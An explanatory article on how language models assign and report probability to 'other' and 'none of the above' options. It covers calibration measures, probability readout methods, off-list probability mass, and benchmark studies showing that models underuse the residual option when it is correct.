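# How language models assign probability to "other" and "none of the above"

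## What is a residual option, and how is a model's probability for it measured?

A residual option is an answer choice that covers every outcome a list does not name, usually worded as "other", "none of the above" or "something else". Exam writers add one to make it harder to answer by elimination. Companies that sort customer messages need one for messages that fit no category, and forecasters need one for candidates not on the list. Language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer all these kinds of questions, and their users often want a probability for each option as well as an answer. A model's residual probability is the probability it gives to the residual option or, if the list has no such option, the probability left over after the named outcomes.

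Suppose a car will not start because its immobiliser no longer recognises the key. A questioner can ask a model for the cause in three ways, giving it the same evidence each time. If the question is open-ended, the model can name the immobiliser. If the model must choose from (A) a flat battery, (B) a failed starter motor, (C) an empty tank, (D) a faulty ignition switch and (E) other, it can choose E, which is correct but not very informative. If the list has only A to D, every available answer is wrong.

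### Three claims that look alike

Choosing "other" for the car means claiming that no listed option is right. A mechanic who has tested all four parts can be fully confident of that and still have no idea what the fault is.

"I do not know which is right" is different because it describes the speaker's knowledge, not the car. Someone who knows nothing about cars might split their belief evenly over A to D and give no probability to any other answer. Declining to answer because of not knowing which answer is right is called abstention.

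"Other" includes causes that nobody has thought of, as well as ordinary ones that the list's author left out to save space. A car owner can be 95% sure that the battery is at fault and still keep 1%, as part of "other", for a fault that appears on no mechanic's checklist.

An abstention option is easy to confuse with "none of the above" because both can appear at the bottom of a list. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) added an option saying that the answer "cannot be determined reliably" and that the question should go to a stronger model. Jev, the commercial model they tested, chose this option on 1.6% of their real-world items, and on only 3 of the 40 that it got wrong. These results are evidence about how readily Jev hands a question over. They are not evidence about whether Jev treats the right answer as missing from the list, because a question can be too hard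 for a model even when the right answer is listed.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and observed frequencies. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (ICLR Blogposts) uses the standard example of weather forecasting, in which it should rain on 70% of days with a 70% forecast of rain over a long run. Similarly, when a model gives "other" a probability of 10%, the correct answer should be missing from the listed options on about one in ten of those questions.

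Researchers usually summarize calibration with one number, the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by probability, find the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Many studies compute this error only for the option that the model ranks highest. A model can then score well even if it gives a badly wrong probability to an "other" option that it ranks third or fourth, so calibration for unlisted outcomes needs to be tested separately.

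### Five ways to read out a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Option-token probability makes direct use of those numbers. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, did it as follows for two models with public weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. They gave each option a code that is a single token, such as A or B, put the material, the question and the options into one prompt, and told the model to reply with the code only. They ran the model once and read off the probability of each code as the next token. Finally they threw away the probability on all other tokens and divided by what remained:

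P(A) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)]

Some outcomes take more than one token. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) asked models to complete sentences about a coin toss, and some of the models split "tails" into two tokens. The team multiplied the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, then divided by the total for heads and tails. Some earlier work put the probabilities through an exponential function before dividing, which makes tiny probabilities come out nearly equal. If heads has 0.0008 and tails 0.0002, plain division gives 80% and 20%, while the exponential version gives almost exactly 50% each.

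Providers of commercial models may not return the token probabilities needed for this measurement. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) reports that OpenAI returns at most the five most probable tokens at each position for its GPT-6 Luna model, and none when the model reasons before answering. Anthropic returns no token probabilities. With a five-token limit, an "other" that ranks sixth is indistinguishable from one with no probability. The paper also cites OpenAI's finding that chat training raised GPT-4's expected calibration error from 0.007 to 0.074 on a subset of the MMLU exam benchmark.

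A stated probability is simpler to get. The researcher asks the model to write a percentage next to each cause, including "other", and reads the numbers from the text. The numbers may not sum to 100, so the researcher has to decide whether to rescale them.

Repeated sampling estimates the residual probability from the model's answers alone. If a model is asked the question 100 times with some randomness switched on and picks "other" 7 times, its estimated residual probability is 7%. These estimates are noisy, which matters most for rare choices. The standard error on that 7% is about 2.6 percentage points, and a model that never picks "other" in 100 tries could still have a true rate of up to about 3%. Gupta and colleagues tried sampling in their coin experiments, found it often unreliable, and read the probabilities directly from the model instead.

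Denney and DiGiuseppe's summary of earlier research suggests that these methods can disagree. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that repeated samples from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and two early Claude models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and that the models' stated confidence was often better calibrated, in some cases with half the error. But Mei and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models often state more than 85% confidence in wrong answers.

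A researcher can also measure residual probability by subtracting the total probability of a model's own guesses from 100%. For example, a model asked for likely reasons a car won't start, with probabilities, might list battery 55%, starter motor 20%, and empty tank 10%. The remaining 15% is the residual probability, even though the model never wrote "other". I would be careful with this method if the prompt asked for exactly three guesses, since much of the 15% may then belong to a fourth cause the model could easily have named.

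### Decision models

The fifth readout comes from decision models, a new type of product. Yang and colleagues define a decision model as one that takes a state (the text to judge), a question and a set of options supplied by the caller, and returns one probability per option in a single pass, without generating any text. TypeSafe, a start-up, released Jev on 14 September 2026, and its founder presented it in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026). Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions have similar interfaces.

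The probabilities always sum to one over the caller's list, so "other" gets a share only if the caller includes it. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) reports that Jev and d1 answered every question whose list had no correct choice, with an average top probability between 0.49 and 0.87. GPT-6 Luna Decisions can abstain from a question, in which case it returns no probabilities and there is no residual probability to measure.

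The vendors themselves claim that these numbers are calibrated. Munot quotes Liquid AI's promise of "calibrated probabilities across a fixed set of outcomes" and TypeSafe's statement that a higher probability should mean a greater chance of being correct. TypeSafe attributes this calibration to a training method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, but it has not published the training data, reward or architecture, so outsiders can only check the results.

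Deußer and colleagues found Jev's probabilities on multiple-option questions well calibrated across their benchmark suite. Denney and DiGiuseppe found them better calibrated than GPT-6 Luna's token probabilities on all eight tasks they compared, but not consistently better than Qwen3.8-27B's. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave 979 answers a probability of 0.9 or more. Those probabilities averaged 0.991, and 97.3% of the answers were correct. Calibration was worse at lower probabilities. The 39 answers between 0.6 and 0.7 averaged 0.646, and 48.7% were correct (confidence interval 34% to 64%).

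Liquid AI's phrase "a fixed set of outcomes" points to a limitation. A decision model can be calibrated on questions whose lists contain the right answer, yet its probabilities may not show when a list omits it.

### What rescaling does to an unlisted outcome

In the car example, suppose that a model asked an open-ended question would name the immobiliser half of the time and one of the four listed causes the other half (these numbers are invented). The researcher then shows it the four causes as options A to D, asks for only a letter, and rescales the probabilities of the four letters.

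| Cause | Asked openly | Next-token probability of the letter | After rescaling over A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: flat battery | 0.30 | 0.598 | 0.600 |
| B: starter motor | 0.10 | 0.199 | 0.200 |
| C: empty tank | 0.06 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| D: ignition switch | 0.04 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Immobiliser | 0.50 | no letter | 0 |
| All other tokens | – | 0.003 | 0 |

The last column leaves out the immobiliser, the explanation the model rated most likely, and raises the battery from 30% to 60% without any new evidence. It still sums to one and looks like a reasonable set of beliefs about a car. Most of the change happened before the rescaling, when the prompt asked for a letter. No letter stood for the immobiliser, and only 0.003 of the total probability was left outside A to D, which the rescaling then removed.

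Rescaling would also have hidden the removal of a larger amount. Suppose a second model puts 0.42, 0.14, 0.084 and 0.056 on the four letters and 0.30 on tokens such as "None" and "It". Its rescaled column is identical to the one in the table. If the list had included E for "other", a model that kept its open beliefs would have put 0.50 on E. Whether real models do anything like this has to be tested.

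### Off-list mass

The 0.003 and the 0.30 are off-list mass, the probability that falls on continuations matching none of the listed options. Most studies discard it, and the careful ones report how much they discarded. Deußer and colleagues found that, on the median question, Qwen3.8-27B put 0.997 of its next-token probability on the valid codes and Gemma-4-E4B put 1.000. The figure was at least 0.93 on 99% of questions.

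Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) measured how much probability ten models put on outcomes outside a list, without using lettered exam questions, in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*. They wrote short scenarios that break off just before the outcome, such as a die that "lands on face number", and listed the valid next words for each. The scenarios covered dice, coins, choices between letters, preferences between labels such as "Left" and "Right", and diagnoses based on health statistics. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, on everything outside the list. Mondal and colleagues call this "missing probability mass", but statisticians use "missing mass" for the total probability of outcomes that have not appeared in a sample, so "off-list mass" is less ambiguous.

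| Model | Dice | Coins | Choice | Preference | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 16.7 | 11.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.6 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 11.3 | 24.9 |
| gemma-3-27b | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.7 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 2.0 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 9.0 | 18.4 |
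| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.3 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 7.1 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.3 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 11.6 | 8.8 |

Mondal and colleagues describe the discarded mass as very low across all settings. That fits the dice, where the ten models average under 1%, but it fits the preference scenarios less well, where the average is about 12%. The discarded mass can include probability for a listed outcome written in an unexpected form, so a large value does not necessarily mean that a model gave much probability to outcomes outside the set. For example, a model may write a die roll as "five" when the valid set has only "5". Mistral-Small's value was 24.9% because the model put the diagnosis in bold, so its next token was a pair of asterisks instead of the word "anxiety".

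Gupta and colleagues left out stranger continuations, such as a coin that landed "on the edge of heads". They checked that these had low probability in their experiments, but acknowledge that their measure would be misleading if a model gave such continuations much probability.

Survey simulations, in which a model stands in for human respondents, handle leftover probability differently. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer World Values Survey questions on behalf of population groups in 59 countries, and read the 20 most probable first tokens. When valid answer letters were missing from the 20, they followed earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues and divided the probability not accounted for by the 20 tokens equally among the missing letters, capping each share at the probability of the least likely valid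 letter that did appear. They then rescaled the probabilities over all valid letters. If no valid letter appeared, they gave every option the same probability.

Suppose the 20 tokens include A at 0.60, B at 0.25 and C at 0.05, plus words that are not options at 0.07 in total, but not D. These add up to 0.97, so D receives the remaining 0.03, which is below the cap of 0.05. Removing the 0.07 on other words and rescaling gives A 0.645, B 0.269, C 0.054 and D 0.032. The rule is a sensible way to fill in a letter that the interface failed to show. But it puts all the probability on the listed answers, and if D is "other", the 0.03 it receives before rescaling is only an upper bound, since the true value could be anything from zero to 0.03.

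Off-list mass is a poor measure of a model's belief in unlisted outcomes. It can be too high, because variant spellings and asterisks count toward it. More often, I think, it is far too low, because a prompt that asks for a letter makes a letter the only sensible continuation, even if the model would have given an unlisted answer about the car when asked an open question. A model that puts 0.997 on the valid codes is following the instruction to reply with a code.

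One of Mondal and colleagues' scenarios shows the gap. The prompt gives rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff, on and off surgical wards, and asks about Sam, a healthcare worker whose ward it does not mention. By those figures, Sam has about a 14.6% chance of burnout, 10.5% of anxiety and 5.4% of depression. The most likely outcome is that Sam has none of them. Its probability is at least about 69.5%, since any overlap between the conditions would raise it. But the prompt ends partway through a sentence about what Sam is most likely to suffer from, which leaves no room for that outcome. Llama-3.3-70B put 99.08% on "anxiety" and less than 1% on the other two conditions together, leaving almost nothing for any other answer.

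## How often do models pick "none of the above" when it is right?

The prompt about Sam didn't offer "none of these" as an answer. Even when a prompt does offer it, language models choose it much less often than they should. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu et al., 2025) tested 28 models on questions from MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. On average, the models got 73.8% of the original questions right. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer, the average fell to 35.0%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

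### Three test designs

Suppose a question asks for the chemical symbol for gold, with the options (A) Ag, (B) Fe, (C) Cu and (D) Au. A researcher can introduce a residual option in three ways.

The most direct method is to replace the correct answer with "none of the above". Suppose a question asks for the chemical symbol for gold, and option D is Au. D becomes "none of the above", which is now right because Au is no longer on the list. If the researcher changes every question this way, the score is the share of questions on which the model picks "none of the above".

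Another way is to replace a random option, or always the one in the same position, with "none of the above". With four options, "none of the above" is then right on about a quarter of the questions, so the score reflects both recognizing that the answer is missing and finding it when it is there.

The researcher can also replace a distractor, such as Fe, with "none of the above". Au stays on the list, so "none of the above" is always wrong. A low score on this version can mean that the model picks "none of the above" too readily.

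The table shows what three imaginary test-takers would score. The first knows the answer to 80% of the original questions but never picks the residual option. The second always picks it, and the third guesses.

| Design | Options for the gold question | Knows 80%, never picks "none" | Always picks "none" | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | Ag, Fe, Cu, Au | 80% | – | 25% |
| Keyed answer replaced | Ag, Fe, Cu, none | 0% | 100% | 25% |
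| Random option replaced | any three of the four, none | about 60% | 25% | 25% |
| Distractor replaced | Ag, Cu, Au, none | about 80% | 0% | 25% |

A model that never picks "none of the above" loses 80 points if the researcher substitutes that option for the correct answer, about 20 if the researcher substitutes it for a random answer, and none if the researcher substitutes it for a wrong answer. In the last case the model may gain slightly, because it has one fewer wrong answer to fall for. Scores from tests that use different designs therefore can't be compared without adjustment.

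Papers also differ in whether they report a drop in percentage points or as a relative percentage. A fall from 80% to 40% is a drop of 40 percentage points, or a relative drop of 50%.

### When the option is right about a quarter of the time

The first result came from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested four of the company's models, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models had been trained to predict text, without the further training that makes a chat assistant. The team replaced option D of each MMLU question with "none of the above", so the new option was right only where D had been marked correct. Tam and colleagues later misdescribed the experiment as replacing the answer marked correct.

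Accuracy fell sharply. The team also plotted option D's token probability against how often D was right, which bears more directly on residual probability than accuracy does. Calibration was much worse when D was "none of the above" than when it was an ordinary answer, and the model seemed "strongly biased against using this option".

Such a bias makes the residual probability too low. If D is right on 25% of questions and a model gives it 10% on average (invented numbers), then A, B and C together get an average of 15 percentage points too much, however sensibly the model divides the probability among them.

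The 52-billion-parameter model still chose "none of the above" too rarely when Kadavath and colleagues put five, and then twenty, worked examples from the test itself in the prompt. They had expected the examples to help, and nearly every prompt with twenty examples would have included at least one question whose correct answer was "none of the above".

Three years later, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, replaced a random option with "none of the above" in seven benchmarks, including MMLU, the science test GPQA and CommonsenseQA. They tested 18 models with public weights from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 families, all from 2023 to early 2025, and put five examples in each prompt. Average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 58.5%. Size made little difference. Chat-trained models with fewer than 10 billion parameters lost 13.2 percentage points, and those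 with 70 billion or more lost 12.9.

The twelve-point drop is much smaller than Tam and colleagues' result, but most of the gap comes from the design. On four-option questions, a model that originally scored 70.8% would lose only about a quarter of its score, or 17.7 points, if it never picked "none of the above" and otherwise answered as before. It would lose less on these benchmarks, because Elhady and colleagues left some questions unaltered and one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten options per question. The average drop is therefore not far from what never picking that option would produce.

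Qwen2.5-7B's score fell 19.7 points from 74.7%. Avoiding "none of the above" would explain at most about 18.7 points of that drop, so the model probably also picked it on some questions that still listed the right answer.

Elhady and colleagues then had 14 of the models write out their reasoning before answering questions from MMLU and related benchmarks. The average drop was 5.2 points with written reasoning and 5.6 without, but it varied a lot between models. With written reasoning, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 14.6 points and the chat-trained version lost only 1.7. Among commercial models from 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4o lost 3.9 points, Gemini Flash 2.0 lost 7.8 and GPT-4o-mini lost 8.2.

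### When the option is always right

Two studies replaced the correct answer in every question with a residual option, so their scores directly measure how often models pick that option when it is right. Tam and colleagues let the models reason in writing first. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, tested 16 models on 13,346 MMLU questions and asked for the letter only. They worded the option as "None of the other answers", which makes sense anywhere in the list. The table gives English MMLU results for a selection of the models, all released between 2023 and early 2025, along with each study's average.

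| Model | Study | Original | Residual option right | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Tam | 90.8% | 65.7% | 25.1 | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Tam | 89.9% | 60.3% | 29.6 | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Tam | 93.4% | 59.2% | 34.2 | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Tam | 89.2% | 48.7% | 40.5 | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Tam | 88.0% | 38.4% | 49.6 | 56% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Tam | 80.2% | 20.6% | 59.6 | 74% |
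| *Average of 28* | Tam | 73.8% | 35.0% | 38.8 | 53% |
| o3-mini | Sánchez Salido | 89% | 65% | 24 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Sánchez Salido | 72% | 60% | 12 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Sánchez Salido | 84% | 58% | 26 | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sánchez Salido | 86% | 40% | 46 | 53% |
| Llama-2-7B | Sánchez Salido | 40% | 29% | 11 | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sánchez Salido | 66% | 9% | 57 | 86% |
| *Average of 16* | Sánchez Salido | 66% | 30% | 36 | 54% |

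Both papers give headline percentages that are easy to misread. Tam and colleagues report a drop of 30–50%, which fits their results only if it means percentage points, since more than half of their models had a relative drop above 50%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues report an average loss of 57% on MMLU, which is the mean of the 16 models' relative drops. The 54% in the table is calculated from the two average scores instead.

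Relative drops can also make a weak model look better than it is. Llama-2-7B and o3-mini have almost the same relative drop, but o3-mini chose the residual option on 65% of the altered questions, while Llama-2-7B chose it on 29%, little better than random guessing. Llama-2-7B's accuracy had less room to fall because it answered few of the original questions correctly.

Six of Tam and colleagues' 28 models, and six of the 16 in the other study, scored below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that simply didn't know the answers would score near 25%, so a score like GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% suggests that it avoids the option. I would not infer this from every low score. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B got only 25.0% on the original questions, and Tam and colleagues capped replies at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off a model that reasons at length before it could answer.

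#### Subjects

The drop is smallest in mathematics. Sánchez Salido and colleagues also used 950 questions from Spanish university entrance exams that had never been public. Since some of these had three options and others four, the team reported a score called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing earns a score of 0, and answering every question correctly earns a 1. On the English version of the exams, o3-mini scored 0.98 in mathematics both before and after the change. Its score fell from 0.65 to 0.05 in literature and from 0.85 to 0.26 in psychology.

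Tam and colleagues found the same pattern. Accuracy fell by 18% in college mathematics and 20% in high school mathematics, compared with 66.3% in business ethics and 61.3% in human aging. They suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem first and then find that it is not among the options. The paper's abstract gives different figures, a 14.6% drop for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics. The two business ethics figures agree if the one in the abstract is in percentage points, because a loss of 48.1 points from a score of about 73% is a relative drop of 66%.

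#### Wording

Tam and colleagues tried four wordings of the residual option on three models. The table shows how often each model picked it when it was right.

| Wording | Llama 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer not found" | 13.4% | 22.4% | 37.6% |
| "No valid options" | 21.6% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| "None of the options given is correct" | 25.6% | 35.8% | 49.4% |
| "None of the above" | 32.3% | 31.7% | 47.6% |

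All three models scored lowest with "Answer not found", and Llama 8B scored almost 19 points lower with it than with "none of the above". It is also the least clear of the four wordings, because it could mean that someone looked for the answer and failed, rather than that the answer isn't in the list. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 31.7% with "none of the above" in this test but 50.2% in the main one, so the differences between wordings are safer to rely on than the scores themselves.

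#### Model generations

Newer models, especially those that reason at length before answering, tend to lose less accuracy. Of the 16 models that Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested, the two they class as reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, had the smallest relative drops on English MMLU. Part of DeepSeek-R1-70B's advantage comes from its low starting point, since its original score was 72%, compared with 78% for Llama-3-70B, an ordinary chat model. In Elhady and colleagues' test with random replacements, a version of Qwen 7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also lost less than Qwen2.5-7B (7.3 points compared with 19.7).

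*On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026), the journal version of the Spanish study, appeared in *IEEE Access* in January 2026. It again covers 16 models, with relative drops from 10% to 93%, and concludes that training for reasoning matters more than size. Despite the later date, its results describe the same generation of models as the 2025 version. No model in any of these studies is newer than early 2025. Given the trend, models released in 2026 probably pick the residual option more often when it is right, but how much more often is unknown.

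#### Confidence

Tam and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o-mini's confidence fell when the right answer was missing. They recorded the token probability of whichever letter the model chose, before and after replacing the right answer. This probability fell by only 0.03 on average. The largest fall in any subject was 0.06, in international law, and in college mathematics it rose by 0.01.

The same model's accuracy fell by 40.5 percentage points in the main test. The comparison is rough because the confidence test asked for an immediate answer, while the main test allowed written reasoning. Still, a user who relied on low confidence to find questions with missing answers would have found few of them with this model.

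### When the option is wrong

A model could get a perfect score in the previous tests by always answering "none of the above", so we also need to know how often models pick it when it is wrong. Tam and colleagues tested this by replacing one of the three wrong answers, chosen at random, with "none of the above". All 28 models scored lower than on the original questions, and the average fell from 73.8% to 67.4%.

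If the models had ignored "none of the above", their scores should have risen a little, because it replaced a wrong answer. They must therefore have picked it by mistake on some questions, even though they underuse it when it is right. When one of the better models picks the option, that is still evidence that the option is right. DeepSeek-V3 picked it on 65.7% of the questions where it was right and on at most 14.8% of those where it was wrong, since 14.8% was the model's total error rate on those questions.

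Training can raise the first of these rates while lowering the second. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on its own worked answers to MMLU questions. Each question appeared in three versions, one unchanged, one with the correct option replaced, and one with an incorrect option replaced. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on correct answers, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

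| Llama 3 8B on MMLU | No such training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| Residual option right | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| Residual option wrong | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |

DPO doubled the share of missing answers that the model detected, but lowered its accuracy by 9.4 points on questions that still listed the right answer. Average accuracy across the two kinds of question rose from 46.3% to 56.2%. That average gives both kinds equal weight. If the answer were missing from only 5% of the lists, the trained model would get about 55% correct, compared with 62% for the original.

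The training partly carried over to GPQA, which it had not covered. With DPO, Llama 3 8B picked the residual option on 38.9% of the GPQA questions where it was right, up from 18.2%, but its score on the questions where that option was wrong fell from 39.0% to 30.0%.

### Human examinees

People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the right answer. Tam and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which average student scores fell by 19.6 percentage points, from 61.4% to 41.8%, a relative drop of 32%. The 28 language models started from a higher average score and lost about twice as many points on average, but DeepSeek-V3's relative drop of 28% was slightly smaller than the students'. The students and the models answered different questions, so this comparison is only rough.

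The reasons may differ too. Elhady and colleagues cite research in which "none of the above" lowered examinees' confidence and led them to avoid it even when it was right. Tam and colleagues mention a similar finding that eyewitnesses tend to pick someone from a line-up even when they should identify nobody.

Exam designers also worry that students can earn the mark without knowing the answer. A student who can rule out Ag, Fe and Cu may choose "none of the above" without knowing the symbol for gold. Likewise, a language model that picks "none of the above" has shown at most that it rejected every listed answer.

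Examiners use a discrimination index to measure how well a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The index is the share of the top 27% who get the question right minus the share of the bottom 27% who do. According to Tam and colleagues, Rich and Johanson found in 1990 that the index was almost the same for questions with and without "none of the above", at 0.581 and 0.584. For language models, it rose from 0.374 to 0.469 in science and mathematics when "none of the above" was the right answer. So the altered questions separate strong models from weak ones, although they are hard for both.

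### Altered questions with no clear answer

Removing the keyed answer can leave a question without a clear right answer. Tam and colleagues cite an embryology question that asks what to call an unborn vertebrate once it has developed the basic structure of its kind. The options are a zygote, a blastocyst, an embryo and a fetus, and the keyed answer is a fetus. Without "a fetus", "an embryo" looks like a better choice than "none of the above" because it is the stage just before, so a well-informed person could pick it and be marked wrong.

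The problem affects every question that asks for the best of several acceptable answers. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that their change would make some questions ambiguous or impossible, but judged it sensible for the "vast majority" of MMLU and altered every question. Sánchez Salido and colleagues searched the text of the questions for existing phrases such as "all of the above", which removes clashes of wording but would not catch the embryo question.

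Elhady and colleagues trained a small classifier to find questions with a single best answer, and left those questions unaltered. In a test against human labels, the classifier identified 98.9% of such questions. It labeled about 20% of MMLU as this type.

Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each question against guidelines, and it rejected more of them. It found 73% of science and mathematics questions suitable, but only 57% in the humanities and just under 50% in the social sciences. GPT-4o and human reviewers agreed 72.4% of the time on a sample of 200 questions, so many of its judgments could be wrong. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and cannot be higher than the raw figure, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong.

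Flawed questions lower the highest score a test-taker can reasonably get. If 20% of the altered questions still list a defensible answer, a test-taker who always chose the best available option would score about 80%, and o3-mini's 65% in the Spanish study would look considerably better. But that study's average of 30% would still be far below 80%.

Four models appear in both keyed-replacement studies, so comparing their scores gives a rough check on how much screening matters. The table shows their scores when the residual option was right, with relative drops in brackets.

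| Model | Tam: screened, with written reasoning | Sánchez Salido: wording filter only, letter only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 44.5% (47%) | 32% (57%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 33.4% (55%) | 29% (57%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.2% (55%) | 26% (59%) |
| Mistral-7B | 8.3% (70%) | 18% (69%) |

Three of the four models did better on the screened questions, by 4 to 13 points, and some of that gain may come from the written reasoning. Mistral-7B did worse, but it got only 27.4% of the original questions right in Tam and colleagues' test, against 59% in the other study, so its scores are weak evidence about the effect of screening. All four still lost about half or more of their original accuracy, so I think ambiguous questions explain only a small part of the drop.

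The strictest check was in a 2025 *JAMA Network Open* study by Bedi and colleagues. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and replaced the answer marked correct in each with "None of the other answers". A clinical expert then reviewed every altered question and found that only 68 had the new option as their one correct answer, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. The expert rejected about a third of the questions, a larger share than Elhady and colleagues' classifier found in MMLU.

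Bedi and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025. PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* lists them as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. All six reasoned in writing before they answered. The Decoder reports that the researchers concluded these models are not ready for clinical work. Unclear questions can explain little of that conclusion, because the expert had screened them out.

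## Why do models pass over "none of the above"?

Flawed questions explain little of the failure, so something else must lead models to avoid a residual option. In the gold question, where the options are Ag, Fe, Cu and "none of the above", a model might answer Ag for several reasons. It may not have learned the symbol for gold, so it can't rule out Ag. It may compare the options with one another and pick the least wrong. The question may have appeared with "Au" so often in its training data that it picks the option closest to it. It may favor a familiar symbol over a phrase that names no element. Or it may be following an instruction to choose.

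Several of these can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the answer | It picks "none" reliably on questions that it can answer without options |
| It takes the least wrong option | It also accepts some wrong options when it sees them one at a time |
| It matches familiar question-answer pairs | It has little trouble with questions that it cannot have seen in training |
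| It favors well-known names | Its wrong choices go mainly to the most famous name |
| It obeys the instruction to choose | A change of instruction changes the result, even when the options are absurd |

### Questions that a model can answer without options

Suppose a question asks for the chemical symbol for gold, and the options include Ag and "none of the above" but not Au. A model that doesn't know the symbol can reasonably pick Ag, which looks like a chemical symbol and could be right. But if the model answers "Au" when asked without options, it only has to check whether Au is on the list. If it still picks Ag, it used the list incorrectly, so failures on questions a model can answer without options are stronger evidence of a problem with how it handles the options.

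A right answer to the original multiple-choice question is weaker evidence of knowledge. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, it will get about 70% right, and one in seven of those right answers will be a lucky guess. Researchers can filter out lucky guesses by repeating the question or shuffling the options. But a model that recognizes the best option every time may still be unable to produce the answer without seeing the options.

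Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, ran the stricter check with 100 common Italian proverbs. They asked 13 models to complete each proverb from its opening words. Then they showed the models four invented endings and a fifth option, "None of the other answers", which was always right. In a third version they added the true ending to the list. They asked each model every question three times and took the majority answer.

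| Model | Completed openly | True ending on the list | True ending missing | Completed openly but missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 91 | 98 | 86 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 100 | 74 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 96 | 99 | 73 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 92 | 64 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 93 | 94 | 46 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92 | 93 | 40 | 52 |
| Grok 3 | 94 | 95 | 26 | 68 |
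| Llama 4 Maverick | 88 | 75 | 6 | 82 |

The last column is the number of proverbs a model completed minus the number for which it picked the residual option. Llama 4 Maverick completed 88 but picked the residual option for only 6, so it must have failed on at least 82 proverbs whose ending it could supply, and not knowing the proverbs can't explain those failures.

Kim and Jung (2026) tested newer models in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. They removed the right option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions and told the models to reply "ABSTAIN" if none of the remaining choices was correct. Under this instruction, "ABSTAIN" means that the answer is missing, not that the model doesn't know it. GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 14.4% of all the questions and on 12.8% of those it had solved in all three runs of the original test. For GPT-4.1-nano, the figures were 52.2% and 45.5%.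 Lack of knowledge therefore accounts for only a small part of these errors.

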